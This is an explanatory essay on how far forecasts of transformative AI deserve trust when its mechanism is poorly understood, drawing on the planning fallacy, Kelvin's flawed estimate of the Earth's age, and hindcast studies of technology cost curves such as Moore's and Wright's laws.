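# Whether to trust forecasts of transformative AI when its mechanism is poorly understood

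## What is being forecast and how

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. For a decade, researchers, forecasters and AI companies have published estimates of when it will arrive, which now shape expectations in government and industry. Forecasters make these estimates by looking at how often comparable events have happened, building quantitative models, extrapolating trends and asking experts. Critics argue that nobody understands what produces general intelligence well enough for such estimates to be reliable, and that people should instead reason from first principles about how the technology works. The two sides disagree more about method than about dates, since someone can expect TAI soon or late and still think the calculation behind a given date was worthless.

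### The target

The term "transformative AI" comes from Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a statement of priorities for the foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. His short definition is AI that brings on a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His longer definition requires any one of three conditions. First, AI systems could do, without human help, everything that scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. Second, they could perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half the world's wages, at about the cost of employing people. Third, a technology that itself consists of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become the main driver of such a transition. Others, including business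 consultants, use "transformative" for much smaller changes, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contrasts that usage with Karnofsky's. Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. TAI is defined by its effect rather than its abilities, so a system that did nothing except speed up science could be transformative without being AGI.

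There is no agreed definition of AGI. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), some commentators think AGI can never be reached, while Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that current models are already a kind of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows how different definitions can lead people to such different conclusions about the same systems. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades systems by how well they perform and across how wide a range of tasks, and it placed the leading language models at the first level. A paper with 33 authors used a psychological theory of human abilities to compare AI systems with a well-educated adult, and found the systems strong on knowledge but very weak at storing long-term memories. The researcher François Chollet instead measures how efficiently a system learns an unfamiliar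 skill. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat an educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. One person did all the scoring, so the result illustrates that the answer can depend on the definition but does not measure how much.

Forecast dates depend heavily on the definition used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and people checked, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The survey's median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The review also distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it measurably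 affects society. American factories, for example, took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

### No earlier case and no accepted theory

Under almost any definition, transformative AI falls outside the range of cases on which anyone has built or tested a forecasting method. A weather service can check its forecasts every day, but no one can score forecasters on the arrival of transformative AI in that way. A good record on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to it.

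Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of cases. Engineers can calculate what load a new bridge design will bear because mechanics also applies to bridges nobody has built. Researchers have no such theory of general intelligence, but they do have scaling laws, which are found by experiment and describe how a model's error at its training task falls along a predictable curve as developers add computation and data. Nobody knows which point on the curve, if any, corresponds to a machine that can do a scientist's job. Sarma and colleagues say that whether more scale will suffice is arguably the central disagreement in the field. They compare the field to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which practitioners do not yet share standards for what counts as evidence.

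Karnofsky accepts most of this, writing that TAI has many of the features he associates with developments that are nearly impossible to forecast. But he also argued that it would be a mistake to dismiss a third transition of this size as unprecedented, because two have happened in about ten thousand years, one of them within the last three hundred. That argument is based on history rather than the details of AI.

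### Outside and inside views

The standard illustration of this move is a story Daniel Kahneman told first with Dan Lovallo in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) and again in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s Kahneman assembled a team to write a curriculum and textbook on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked each member to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that around 40 per cent had never finished, and that he could recall none of the rest taking less than seven years or more than ten. He rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished some eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its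 enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the textbook.

Fox's own written estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's. He knew the history but had not connected it with the current project. He and his colleagues had taken the inside view, which means forecasting a case from its own details and causes. They considered the chapters already written, the chapters to come, and a margin for delay. Taking the outside view means forecasting a case with little regard to its details, based on the outcomes of similar past cases, which are called its reference class.

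Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's figures and the outcome a fluke that should not count as evidence for the outside view. The outside view supplies a baseline, which the forecaster then adjusts for whatever is special about the case, and even the baseline depends on a well-chosen reference class.

Better evidence comes from experiments on the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting one's own project to go to plan while knowing that most such projects run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would submit it. Those who finished had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Only 29.7 per cent of the whole group met their own best estimate. The students also predicted when they would submit if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Those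 predictions averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students met them. The forecasts still contained information, because students who predicted a longer wait tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77.

In a later experiment, the same researchers gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. Students who simply predicted when they would finish expected to take 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. Recalling earlier assignments first made almost no difference. A third group had to describe how this assignment could come to follow their usual pattern, and they predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0. Yet their typical miss was 1.9 days, against 1.8 for the students who simply predicted, because their errors went in both directions instead of being mostly too early. People who cite the research seldom mention this, but it matters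 for a one-off event because consulting the past removed an error that many forecasts shared and left any single forecast about as far off as before.

All of these students had written essays and done assignments before. People disagree about whether the lesson applies to an event like TAI. According to the LessWrong forum's reference entry on the two views, the economist Robin Hanson would extend the method to the far future. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that one year's Christmas shopping is much more like the next year's than the invention of the internet is like the invention of agriculture.

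The term "outside view" has also broadened in meaning. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) listed the things he had heard people call an outside view. They included base rates from a reference class, trend extrapolation, averaging the results of several methods, deferring to expert surveys or markets, shifting a date to allow for other people's bias, and the feeling that a claim sounds too strange to be true. He made a second list for "inside view", and Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of the computation that TAI would need, appeared on both. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

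Kokotajlo, who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, objected that people were trusting untested practices because reference classes had done well in experiments. He had no objection to the tools themselves. But someone who adds ten years to a forecast because AI enthusiasts are biased, for example, has picked the number ten by intuition. He advised people to drop the phrases "inside view" and "outside view" and name the method they were using. One later reviewer of the essay kept the phrases because he thought reasoning from patterns does differ from reasoning about mechanisms, but he no longer took "outside" to imply scientific support. Both therefore agree that calling a TAI forecast an outside view gives no reason to believe it.

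### Four methods

Following Kokotajlo's advice, one can separate four ways of arriving at a forecast.

A reference-class forecaster picks a set of past cases, counts how often or how quickly the outcome occurred, and applies the result to the new case. The method needs a fair number of past cases that closely resemble the new one. With three or four loosely similar events, the forecast is an analogy, as Kokotajlo notes, and deserves less trust.

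An explicit model computes the forecast from stated variables, parameters and equations. The modeller might estimate how much computation TAI requires, how fast computation gets cheaper and how much someone will spend on it, and then solve for the first year in which that budget buys enough computation. If an input is uncertain, the modeller enters a range of values, and the result is a probability distribution over many years.

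Trend extrapolation extends a measured series into the future. According to figures that Sarma and colleagues cite, developers of the largest AI models have increased the computation used in training four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold a year, four more years would multiply it by 625. This projection assumes that the growth continues. Using it to forecast TAI also assumes that the measured quantity governs when TAI arrives, which cannot be established from the series itself.

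First-principles reasoning starts from how the technology works, usually without equations. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that language models that predict the next word cannot reach human-level intelligence, because they have no model of the world and cannot plan. Others see no reason in principle why larger models should stop improving. Karnofsky preferred this kind of approach in 2016, when he went through recent progress with a few technical advisers and tried to list the remaining obstacles. Unlike a base rate, such an argument can deal with a case that has no precedent. But it rarely yields a date, and people who know the technology well can find opposite arguments convincing.

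Real forecasts mix these methods. Cotra's model includes trends, and a forecaster needs some argument about mechanism to decide which trend to extend. Surveys and prediction markets collect answers that people may have reached by any of the four methods, or by none.

### Wrong values and wrong models

A model can fail in two ways, and how much a wide range of outcomes should reassure us depends on which kind of failure it is. Suppose a town wants to know when its new reservoir will fill. The reservoir can hold 10 million litres and a stream brings in 100,000 litres a day, so the town's engineer divides the capacity by the daily inflow and forecasts 100 days.

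If the stream in fact brings 80,000 litres a day, the reservoir takes 125 days to fill. This is a parameter error, a wrong value in a model whose form is adequate. The engineer can guard against it with a sensitivity analysis, varying the inputs to see how much the answer changes. If the flow is between 50,000 and 200,000 litres a day, the reservoir will fill in 50 to 200 days.

Now suppose that the flow is exactly as measured, but the bed leaks and the reservoir loses 2 per cent of its water each day. When the reservoir is half full, the leak removes 100,000 litres a day, as much as the stream brings in, so the water stops rising and the reservoir never fills. This is a structural error because the model leaves out a cause. The engineer's careful range of 50 to 200 days excludes this outcome, and measuring the stream more precisely would not have revealed it. Early observation would hardly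 have helped either, because after five days the reservoir holds only 4 or 5 per cent less than the formula predicts, which looks like a small mistake in the flow.

Forecasts of transformative AI can be wrong about their input values or about the structure of their models. Estimates of the brain's computing capacity, one such input, differ by several powers of ten, and a modeller can enter that spread as a range. Whether a machine with as much computation as a brain would therefore have general intelligence is a question about the model's structure. Sarma and colleagues observe that models built on this comparison assume the link without demonstrating it.

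### The dispute

A foundation that funds research, or a legislature that writes rules for AI, acts on some expectation about timing whether or not anyone writes it down. Karnofsky faulted the expert surveys of his day because respondents seemed to answer off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts that someone could investigate. With a rough model, another person can at least see the assumptions, reject one and recompute. A model may also show which unknown matters most. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how fast AI would improve once it begins to do AI research has uncertain inputs, but it showed that people disagree about the pace largely because they disagree about one of those inputs, the speed at which AI can take over research work. Forecasters can also use a model without claiming certainty. Karnofsky said he had seen no data or argument that should give anyone confidence about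 timelines, and in the same essay he put the chance of TAI within twenty years at 10 per cent or more.

Sceptics reply that a calculation is only as well informed as its inputs. If the result depends mainly on one input, and that input is a guess spanning several powers of ten, then the result is also a guess, and people who began with a different one have no reason to change their minds. An error in the model's structure makes this worse, because the published range covers only the uncertainty the modeller thought of. These sceptics conclude that nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, and that effort should go into understanding its mechanism, which may support firm conclusions about what will happen even if it supports none about when.

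The sceptics' claim that TAI forecasts carry no information is a strong one, because a forecast can be badly wrong and still be informative. The thesis students' predictions were off by three weeks on average, yet they distinguished the faster students from the slower ones quite well. To support their claim, sceptics have to argue that a TAI forecast would have been much the same whatever the truth was. Modellers have to show that the form of their model is close enough to right, because otherwise stating their assumptions improves only their argument and not their forecast. TAI has not arrived, so neither side can yet test its claim against the outcome. Older forecasts that people made without knowing the mechanism can provide some evidence, and so can the nearer events that AI forecasters predicted.

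## Kelvin's age of the Earth and the missing mechanism

In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Earth had solidified about 98 million years ago. His mathematics was sound, he used the best measurements available, and he gave an error range of 20 to 400 million years. The Earth is in fact about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin was dating a past event, but like people who forecast transformative AI, he had no known case on which to check his method. No planet's age was known, so the accuracy of his estimate depended on whether he was right about how the Earth loses heat.

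### The cooling Earth

Wherever people had dug deep enough, the rock got warmer with depth, which means heat is flowing out of the Earth. In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862), Kelvin supposed that the planet began as molten rock and froze solid at a uniform temperature. Its surface would then have cooled almost at once, much as a lava flow becomes cool enough to walk on within weeks. From then on, heat could have left the interior only by conduction, passing from hotter rock to the cooler rock next to it.

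Cooling by conduction takes four times as long to reach twice the depth. *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (England, Molnar and Richter, 2007) illustrates this with a roast turkey moved from a hot oven to a freezer 200 °C colder. After 5 minutes the outer centimetre has cooled, and the temperature gradient there is 20 degrees per millimetre of depth. After 20 minutes the outer 2 centimetres have cooled, and the gradient is 10 degrees per millimetre. Someone who measures a gradient of 5 degrees per millimetre can therefore work out that the turkey went into the freezer 80 minutes ago.

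Kelvin did the same for the Earth. Let T be the initial temperature of the rock, measured from that of the surface, and G the temperature gradient near the surface today. The thermal diffusivity κ describes how readily heat spreads through rock. After a time t, conduction leaves a surface gradient of G = T/√(πκt), and solving for t gives the age:

t = T²/(πκG²)

Kelvin set T at 7,000 °F, a high estimate of rock's melting temperature. He set κ at 400 square feet per year, based on measurements of underground temperature. Measured gradients ranged from 1 °F per 110 feet to 1 °F per 15 feet, and he set G at the commonly accepted average of 1 °F per 50 feet. These values make T² 49 million and πκG² about 0.503, so t is about 97.5 million years. By that age the cooled layer would be roughly 66 miles thick, and the rock below it would have kept nearly all its original heat.

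### A range that left out the answer

Kelvin knew that his inputs were uncertain. A melting temperature of 10,000 °F would double the age to 200 million years. Differences between the rocks at three sites near Edinburgh could cut the estimate almost in half or raise it by somewhat more than half. Nobody knew how the conductivity of rock changes at high temperatures, or how much heat molten rock gives off as it freezes. He therefore allowed "very wide limits" of 20 to 400 million years.

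These doubts were all about the values in the formula. To get 4.5 billion years from it, Kelvin would have needed an Earth that started at about 47,500 °F, or ground that warmed with depth by only 1 °F every 340 feet. Even the highest starting temperature he considered, combined with the lowest gradient he quoted and his largest correction for rock type, gives only about 1.5 billion years. A more thorough sensitivity analysis would probably have made him more confident, because no believable inputs led to the true age.

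Kelvin considered whether chemical reactions deep underground might be generating the heat, but he thought this "extremely improbable" and preferred to treat the Earth as an inert body. He also argued that the interior was solid. Experiments had shown that melted granite and slate shrink by about 20 per cent when they freeze, so he reasoned that an early crust would have broken up and sunk, and the planet would have solidified from the bottom upwards. These were serious arguments, but his range allowed only for error in the model's parameters, not for structural error, such as one of these arguments being wrong.

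Better data then made Kelvin's estimate less accurate. In an 1897 address, *The Age of the Earth as an Abode Fitted for Life*, he narrowed the range to between 20 and 40 million years, and probably much nearer 20. Kelvin had assumed that rock melts at 3,871 °C (7,000 °F), but Carl Barus had found that a typical basalt was thoroughly liquid at 1,200 °C. Because the formula squares the temperature, that correction alone cut the age to just under 10 million years. The geologist Clarence King also allowed for the effect of pressure on melting and got 24 million, and Kelvin's own recalculation was close to that. The top of Kelvin's range was too low by a factor of 11 in 1862 and by a factor of more than 100 in 1897.

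*John Perry's Neglected Critique of Kelvin's Age for the Earth* (2007) repeated Kelvin's calculation with modern values and got 24 to 96 million years, so his error did not come from the inputs.

Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age seemed to independently confirm his estimate of the Earth's. He had calculated that the Sun could have shone at its present rate for no more than 100 million years if its energy came from its material falling together under gravity. King argued that because the two ages agreed, anyone who proposed a longer history bore the burden of proof. But the agreement was a coincidence, because the two calculations failed for different reasons. The one for the Sun failed because the Sun runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody then knew about.

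### What the rocks suggested

Geologists estimated spans of time from the thickness of sediments and the slow rate of erosion. Charles Darwin estimated that the Weald, a region of southern England, had taken 300 million years to erode. As the historian Frank James explains, Darwin's theory of natural selection required such long periods, so a young Earth would have cast serious doubt on it.

Other geologists got very different answers from the same kind of evidence, as Kelvin pointed out in 1897. Darwin had assumed that the sea wears back a cliff by an inch a century. John Phillips preferred an inch a year, which reduced Darwin's figure for the Weald to less than a hundredth of its size. Joseph Jukes thought the true figure might be anywhere from 3 million to 30 billion years. Phillips also estimated, from the thickness of all the known strata, that life was between 38 and 96 million years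 old. Andrew Ramsay told Kelvin in 1867 that he could accept 10 billion years of geological history, while William Sollas in 1895 allowed less than 17 million years since the start of the Cambrian period. In his textbook, Geikie (1902) settled on probably not much less than 100 million years since the earliest life.

Geologists could see from the rocks how much had changed but not how fast, so each one's answer depended on the rate he assumed. According to England and his co-authors, geologists' estimates were as wrong as Kelvin's and often more so. Many geologists nevertheless knew their subject well enough to recognize that 20 or 40 million years was too short, even though they could not give a reliable number of their own. *Geological Time* (1895), in the New Zealand newspaper *Tuapeka Times*, reported that the united opposition of geologists and biologists had also prompted John Perry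 to go over the physics again.

### Perry's objection

Perry, an engineer who had once worked as Kelvin's assistant, found the flaw in 1894. He failed to persuade Kelvin in private and published his criticism in *Nature* the next year. He wrote that it was hopeless to expect an error in Kelvin's calculations, so he examined the assumptions instead.

In Kelvin's model, the cooled outer layer keeps thickening and the temperature gradient near the surface keeps falling. Perry saw that if heat moved more easily in the deep interior than near the surface, the interior would keep supplying heat to the bottom of a thin outer layer. That layer would stop thickening, and the gradient would stay steep for far longer, so a steep gradient would no longer be a sign of a young Earth.

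He suggested that hot rock might conduct heat better than cold rock, and that the deep Earth might contain more iron, which conducts well. His most important suggestion was convection, in which heat is carried by hot material rising and cool material sinking. In his simplest model, a solid lid of thickness L covers an interior so well mixed that it has a single temperature. The interior loses heat through the lid in proportion to its temperature, so it cools exponentially. Its temperature falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value in a time RL/(3κ), where R is the Earth's radius. For a lid 50 kilometres thick, that is about 3 billion years, and today's gradient is compatible with any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

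Real convection does not mix the interior perfectly. In a second letter, *On the Age of the Earth* (1895), Perry developed the mathematics further with help from the physicist Oliver Heaviside. England and his co-authors report that the two men still obtained ages of billions of years when they assumed the interior carried heat about 100 times as well as the lid. Modern estimates of this ratio for the mantle, the thick layer of rock beneath the crust, range from 30 to 100.

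Kelvin replied in a letter that *Scientific American* reprinted as *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*. In one estimate, Perry had assumed that the conductivity of rock rises by 75 per cent for every 100 °C. Kelvin cited new measurements by Robert Weber, who had found that conductivity barely changed with heating in basalt and marble and fell in rock salt, anhydrite and quartz. Kelvin's own tests on slate and sandstone also suggested a fall. This was a good answer to the suggestion that hot rock conducts better, but Kelvin did not mention convection. *On the Age of the World as Depending on the Condition of the Interior* (1895) took the measurements as near proof that Perry's hypothesis had no support, and concluded that geologists now had even less time to work with.

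### Radioactivity

In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde showed that radioactive decay releases heat. Ernest Rutherford liked to tell how he lectured on the subject the following year and noticed Kelvin in the audience. He eased the awkwardness by remarking that Kelvin had limited the Earth's age provided that no new source of heat was discovered. Many people, including professional geologists, still believe that Kelvin's estimate was wrong because he did not know about radioactivity.

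England and his co-authors checked this by adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's calculation, and found that it would have left his estimate virtually unchanged. Radioactivity generates about 20 trillion watts inside the Earth, around half of what the planet now loses, but most of that heat arises deep in the mantle, which is 2,900 kilometres thick. In a solid Earth, conduction could bring up heat from only the outer 100 kilometres or so in 100 million years, and that layer contains about 5 per cent of the mantle's volume.

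Convection therefore mattered much more than radioactivity to the failure of Kelvin's calculation. A physicist who added radioactive heat to the model but kept its solid interior would have filled a real gap and still got the wrong answer. Radioactivity did make it possible to find the right one, because radioactive elements decay at steady rates that let scientists date rocks. Within a few years, these dates had raised estimates of the Earth's age to 2 billion years. Perry's model could not have settled the age, because it showed that the Earth's heat flow is compatible with a very wide range of ages.

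### Whether anyone could have known

The American geologist Thomas Chamberlin thought Kelvin's certainty was unjustified, whatever the Earth's true age. In *Lord Kelvin's Address on the Age of the Earth* (1899), he thanked Kelvin for restraining geologists who had assumed unlimited time, but warned against being taken in by "an elaborate and elegant mathematical process built upon unfortified premises".

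Chamberlin mainly attacked the premise that the Earth had once been a white-hot liquid. If it had grown slowly from falling meteorites, the heat of each impact could have escaped before the next, and the planet might have stayed mostly solid, with metal scattered through the rock. The metal would then have sunk over geological time, releasing heat. A colleague calculated that complete separation of metal from rock could warm the whole Earth by more than 3,000 °C. Four years before Curie and Laborde published their result, Chamberlin also asked whether atoms might contain enormous stores of energy.

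Chamberlin was right about atoms, whose energy turned out to power the Sun. He also questioned Kelvin's assumption that the Earth began molten, but that assumption was not what made Kelvin's estimate of its age so low. Chamberlin saw that Kelvin's premises were weak without knowing which one would fail, and he did not claim to have proved his alternative. His criticism was enough to show that Kelvin's upper limit was unsafe, but not to establish how old the Earth was.

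Kelvin's own figures showed which assumption needed checking. In *The Doctrine of Uniformity in Geology Briefly Refuted* (1865), he calculated that the heat lost in 20 billion years at the present rate would warm a hundred Earths' worth of rock by 100 °C, which is equivalent to warming one Earth by 10,000 °C. At that rate, an Earth that started at 3,900 °C held enough heat to last over 7 billion years. His estimate of 98 million years came entirely from the assumption that heat below the outermost layer could hardly get out.

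Kelvin believed this because the tides showed that the outer 1,500 kilometres or more of the Earth were as rigid as steel. But tides stress rock for only hours at a time, and his model needed it to stay rigid for 100 million years. Perry pointed out that passages in mines slowly close up, and he contrasted rock with cobbler's wax. The comparison should have impressed Kelvin, who liked to demonstrate that bullets placed on a layer of such wax sink through it within a year. Geologists already had reason to think that the mantle could flow, since mountain ranges appeared to float on it.

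By 1895, a well-informed person could have known that Kelvin's upper limit was unreliable. Nobody could have calculated the right age, and accepting Perry's argument would not have removed the separate limit that the Sun seemed to impose. The reasonable response would have been to extend the range upwards by a large factor, but Kelvin went on to narrow it.

His estimate also fails the test of whether it would have changed if the truth had been different. In Perry's model with a 50-kilometre lid, an Earth either 100 million or 2 billion years old would have a heat flow within the range measured today. With modern inputs, Kelvin's formula would give an age of less than 100 million years in either case. The estimate was still informative about much longer periods, because an Earth of unlimited age would have gone cold. England and his co-authors credit the dispute with persuading geologists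 that the Earth had a finite age and that they should try to measure it.

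## Technology cost curves that extrapolate well without a mechanism

People who forecast technology costs have no accepted theory of why solar panels became over two thousand times cheaper while the price of coal showed no long-term trend. But they can test a forecasting rule on price records for dozens of products, whereas Kelvin had a detailed physical theory and no planet of known age to check it on. Some very simple rules do well on these records, which is the best evidence that people can forecast a trend without being able to explain it.

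### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law began as a prediction by Gordon Moore, a former head of the chipmaker Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now also use the name for a broader claim, that the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time. If y is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, t is time in years, and B and μ are constants for that technology, then

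y = B e^(−μt)

Wright's law goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacture. Here the cost depends on x, the total number of units made so far, and falls by a fixed share each time that total doubles:

y = B x^(−w)

Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−w), so if w is 0.33 the cost falls by about 20 per cent. Wright's own evidence was narrower than the law. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that he studied how manufacturers got better at building a fixed design, not improvements from new designs.

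People usually explain Wright's law as learning by doing, whereas under Moore's law costs fall with time, whatever anyone does. Yet the two laws give the same forecast if cumulative output grows exponentially. If cumulative output grows at a rate g and costs fall at a rate μ, the exponent in Wright's law is w = μ/g. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) found that the logarithm of solar panel prices fell by 0.121 a year while the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318. The ratio gives a w of 0.38, or a 23 per cent fall in price each time cumulative production doubles.

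### Forecasting the past

Researchers test such rules with hindcasts, which forecast past events using only the data available beforehand. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) did this for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of records for each. It compared six formulas, including Wright's law and Moore's law. One that made cost depend on both time and output fitted past prices well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it. Over a total of 37,745 forecasts, the other five performed about equally well, with Wright's law slightly ahead of Moore's. Typical forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 1.5 ten years ahead and 2.8 twenty years ahead.

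Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took a different approach to Moore's law. Instead of fitting a line through all the past prices, they treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log y(t) = log y(t−1) − μ + n(t)

In the model, the logarithm of cost falls each year by a steady amount μ, the drift, plus or minus a random shock n. Shocks are permanent, so each year's change starts from the previous year's cost. To make a forecast, the forecaster averages the last m yearly changes and extends that average from the latest cost. This takes, in their words, "no direct information about the underlying technology-specific stories".

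Farmer and Lafond applied this rule to 53 technologies and made 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead, each from only six years of prices. Prices that fell faster also fluctuated more. Transistors became roughly 150 times cheaper in an average decade, while the price of milk fell by only 2 per cent a year, and the typical yearly shock to the price of transistors was about ten times as large as the shock to the price of milk.

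### What a short record costs

The random walk makes it possible to work out how large the errors should be. Let K² be the variance of the yearly shocks. Over τ years the shocks add up to a variance of K²τ, which no amount of past data can reduce. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only m changes, and that estimate has a variance of K²/m. An error in the drift repeats every year, so after τ years it has grown τ times as large and its variance τ² times as large. The total is

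K²(τ + τ²/m)

For a forecast ten years ahead, the bracket is 10 + 100/6, or about 26.7, with six yearly changes and 10 + 100/20, or 15, with twenty. The short record makes the variance 78 per cent larger and the typical error a third larger. For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond put K at 0.15, so one standard deviation would be a factor of about 2.2 with the short record and 1.8 with the long one. Even an unlimited record would only reduce the factor to 1.6. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so when a forecast reaches further ahead than the record goes back, error in the estimated trend adds more to the variance than future shocks do.

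A short record also makes the forecast's uncertainty harder to judge, because the forecaster has to estimate the volatility, K, from the same few changes. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by multiplying the expected squared error, measured against the estimated K, by (m−1)/(m−3). This raises the error from 26.7 to about 44 with six yearly changes, but only from 15 to about 17 with twenty. A forecaster who has six changes and takes the estimated volatility at face value will therefore give a range that is much too narrow.

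In the hindcasts, errors grew with the forecasting horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond explained the difference by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next. They chose the size of this carry-over to match the observed errors. Estimating it directly from the price records gave a much smaller value, which did not account for the errors. Their error ranges are therefore based partly on how wrong the rule had been before. That is sensible with thousands of past errors, but nobody has a comparable set for forecasts of transformative AI.

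The hindcasts also cannot show which law describes the cause of falling costs. When Lafond and colleagues tested Wright's law on 51 technologies, it did only slightly better than Moore's, even though they had given it the true figures for future production. Cumulative production had mostly grown so smoothly that it was hard to distinguish from the passage of time. They stress that nobody has established that production lowers costs, and lower prices may also increase production. If a government suddenly bought far more solar panels, Wright's law would predict a faster fall in price and Moore's would not. The mechanism therefore matters to someone deciding whether to change conditions, though a forecaster can ignore it while conditions stay the same.

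### Models against experts

Most technology forecasts come from experts rather than formulas. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked both kinds of forecast against the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The formula-based forecasts came from four models based on Moore's or Wright's law.

The models' ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, contained the real cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' median forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, from CMCC, a research centre linked to one of the authors. But the median forecasts of both experts and models were too high for five of the six technologies.

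This was a small test, covering at most ten years and six technologies from one sector. Meng and colleagues suspect that widespread policies, along with social and market forces, changed the whole sector and made progress faster than past data implied. If so, the misses had a common cause and should not count as separate evidence. Meng and colleagues also warn against concluding that models beat experts in general.

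Other evidence from energy also shows experts underestimating progress. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that wind costs fell so quickly that experts surveyed in 2020 expected 2050 costs to be half what experts had predicted in 2015. For batteries, *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts that pointed to about $100 per kilowatt-hour around 2050. Prices reached that level in 2024. Experts have also overestimated progress. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

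Experts may be more useful when the question is closer to what they know. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much customisation it needs. Researchers then look up how fast costs fell for past technologies with similar ratings. When they checked the method against solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83 to 100 per cent of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. So some understanding of a technology can help a forecaster choose a rate of progress, even without a theory that predicts the rate. This is particularly useful for new technologies, which have no long price record to extend.

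### The technologies that get a curve

The hindcasts cover technologies that someone had a reason to track. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of cost and production data with no gaps, which excludes a product that fails after three years. Lafond and colleagues took most of their data from published experience curves and say it probably has "a strong sample bias".

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They wanted to study improving technologies, but they identified them using the whole record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. This may not have made the errors look much smaller, since the rule can extend a rising cost as easily as a falling one. But it means the remaining 53 technologies cannot be used to estimate how often a promising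 one stops improving. Farmer and Lafond found much the same results when they repeated the analysis on random halves of their data. That check would reveal whether a few odd cases were driving the result, but not a bias that all the cases share.

Forecasts based on AI trends raise the same concern, because people tend to plot the measures on which AI has been improving and then argue that the improvement will continue. To judge how much confidence that argument deserves, one would need to know how many trends once looked equally good and then stopped.

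### When the trend changes

Several of the price records contain breaks, where the rate of progress changed. Farmer and Lafond did not model these separately, but the breaks added to the errors in their hindcasts. They concluded that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. This is a good argument for trusting forecasts of similar technologies, but it gives little reason to rule out a break larger than any in the sample.

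Progress can also depart from a trend in either direction. In the hindcasts, it tended to be slightly slower than forecast beyond eleven years, where there was much less data. In Meng's comparison, it was faster than forecast. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of launching a kilogram into space has followed Wright's law closely, but the curve has probably become steeper since about 2010. Over long periods, computing has improved faster than any single exponential, so Nagy and colleagues suggested that Moore's law is a reasonable approximation only over short spans.

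A young technology's record may also be too short to show what kind of curve it is on. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolysers, machines that make hydrogen from water. A modeller has to decide whether experience carries over between types of electrolyser and between regions. Different reasonable answers lead to substantially different projected costs, even with the same assumed rate of learning, so the danger is a structural error like the one in Kelvin's model.

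### From a trend to an event

These studies all forecast a quantity that people were already measuring and would continue to measure. Someone who uses a trend to predict when transformative AI will arrive must also estimate what value the quantity will have at that point.

That second step is easy if the event is defined by the quantity, because everyone can agree on whether it has happened. Farmer and Lafond estimated when solar panels would become cheaper than an imaginary competitor whose price was a third of theirs in 2013 and stayed level on average. With solar prices falling by about 10 per cent a year, the expected crossing was eleven years later, in 2024. The date was still very uncertain, because one standard deviation in the solar price after eleven years is, by their formula, a factor of about 2.2, or nearly eight years of normal progress.

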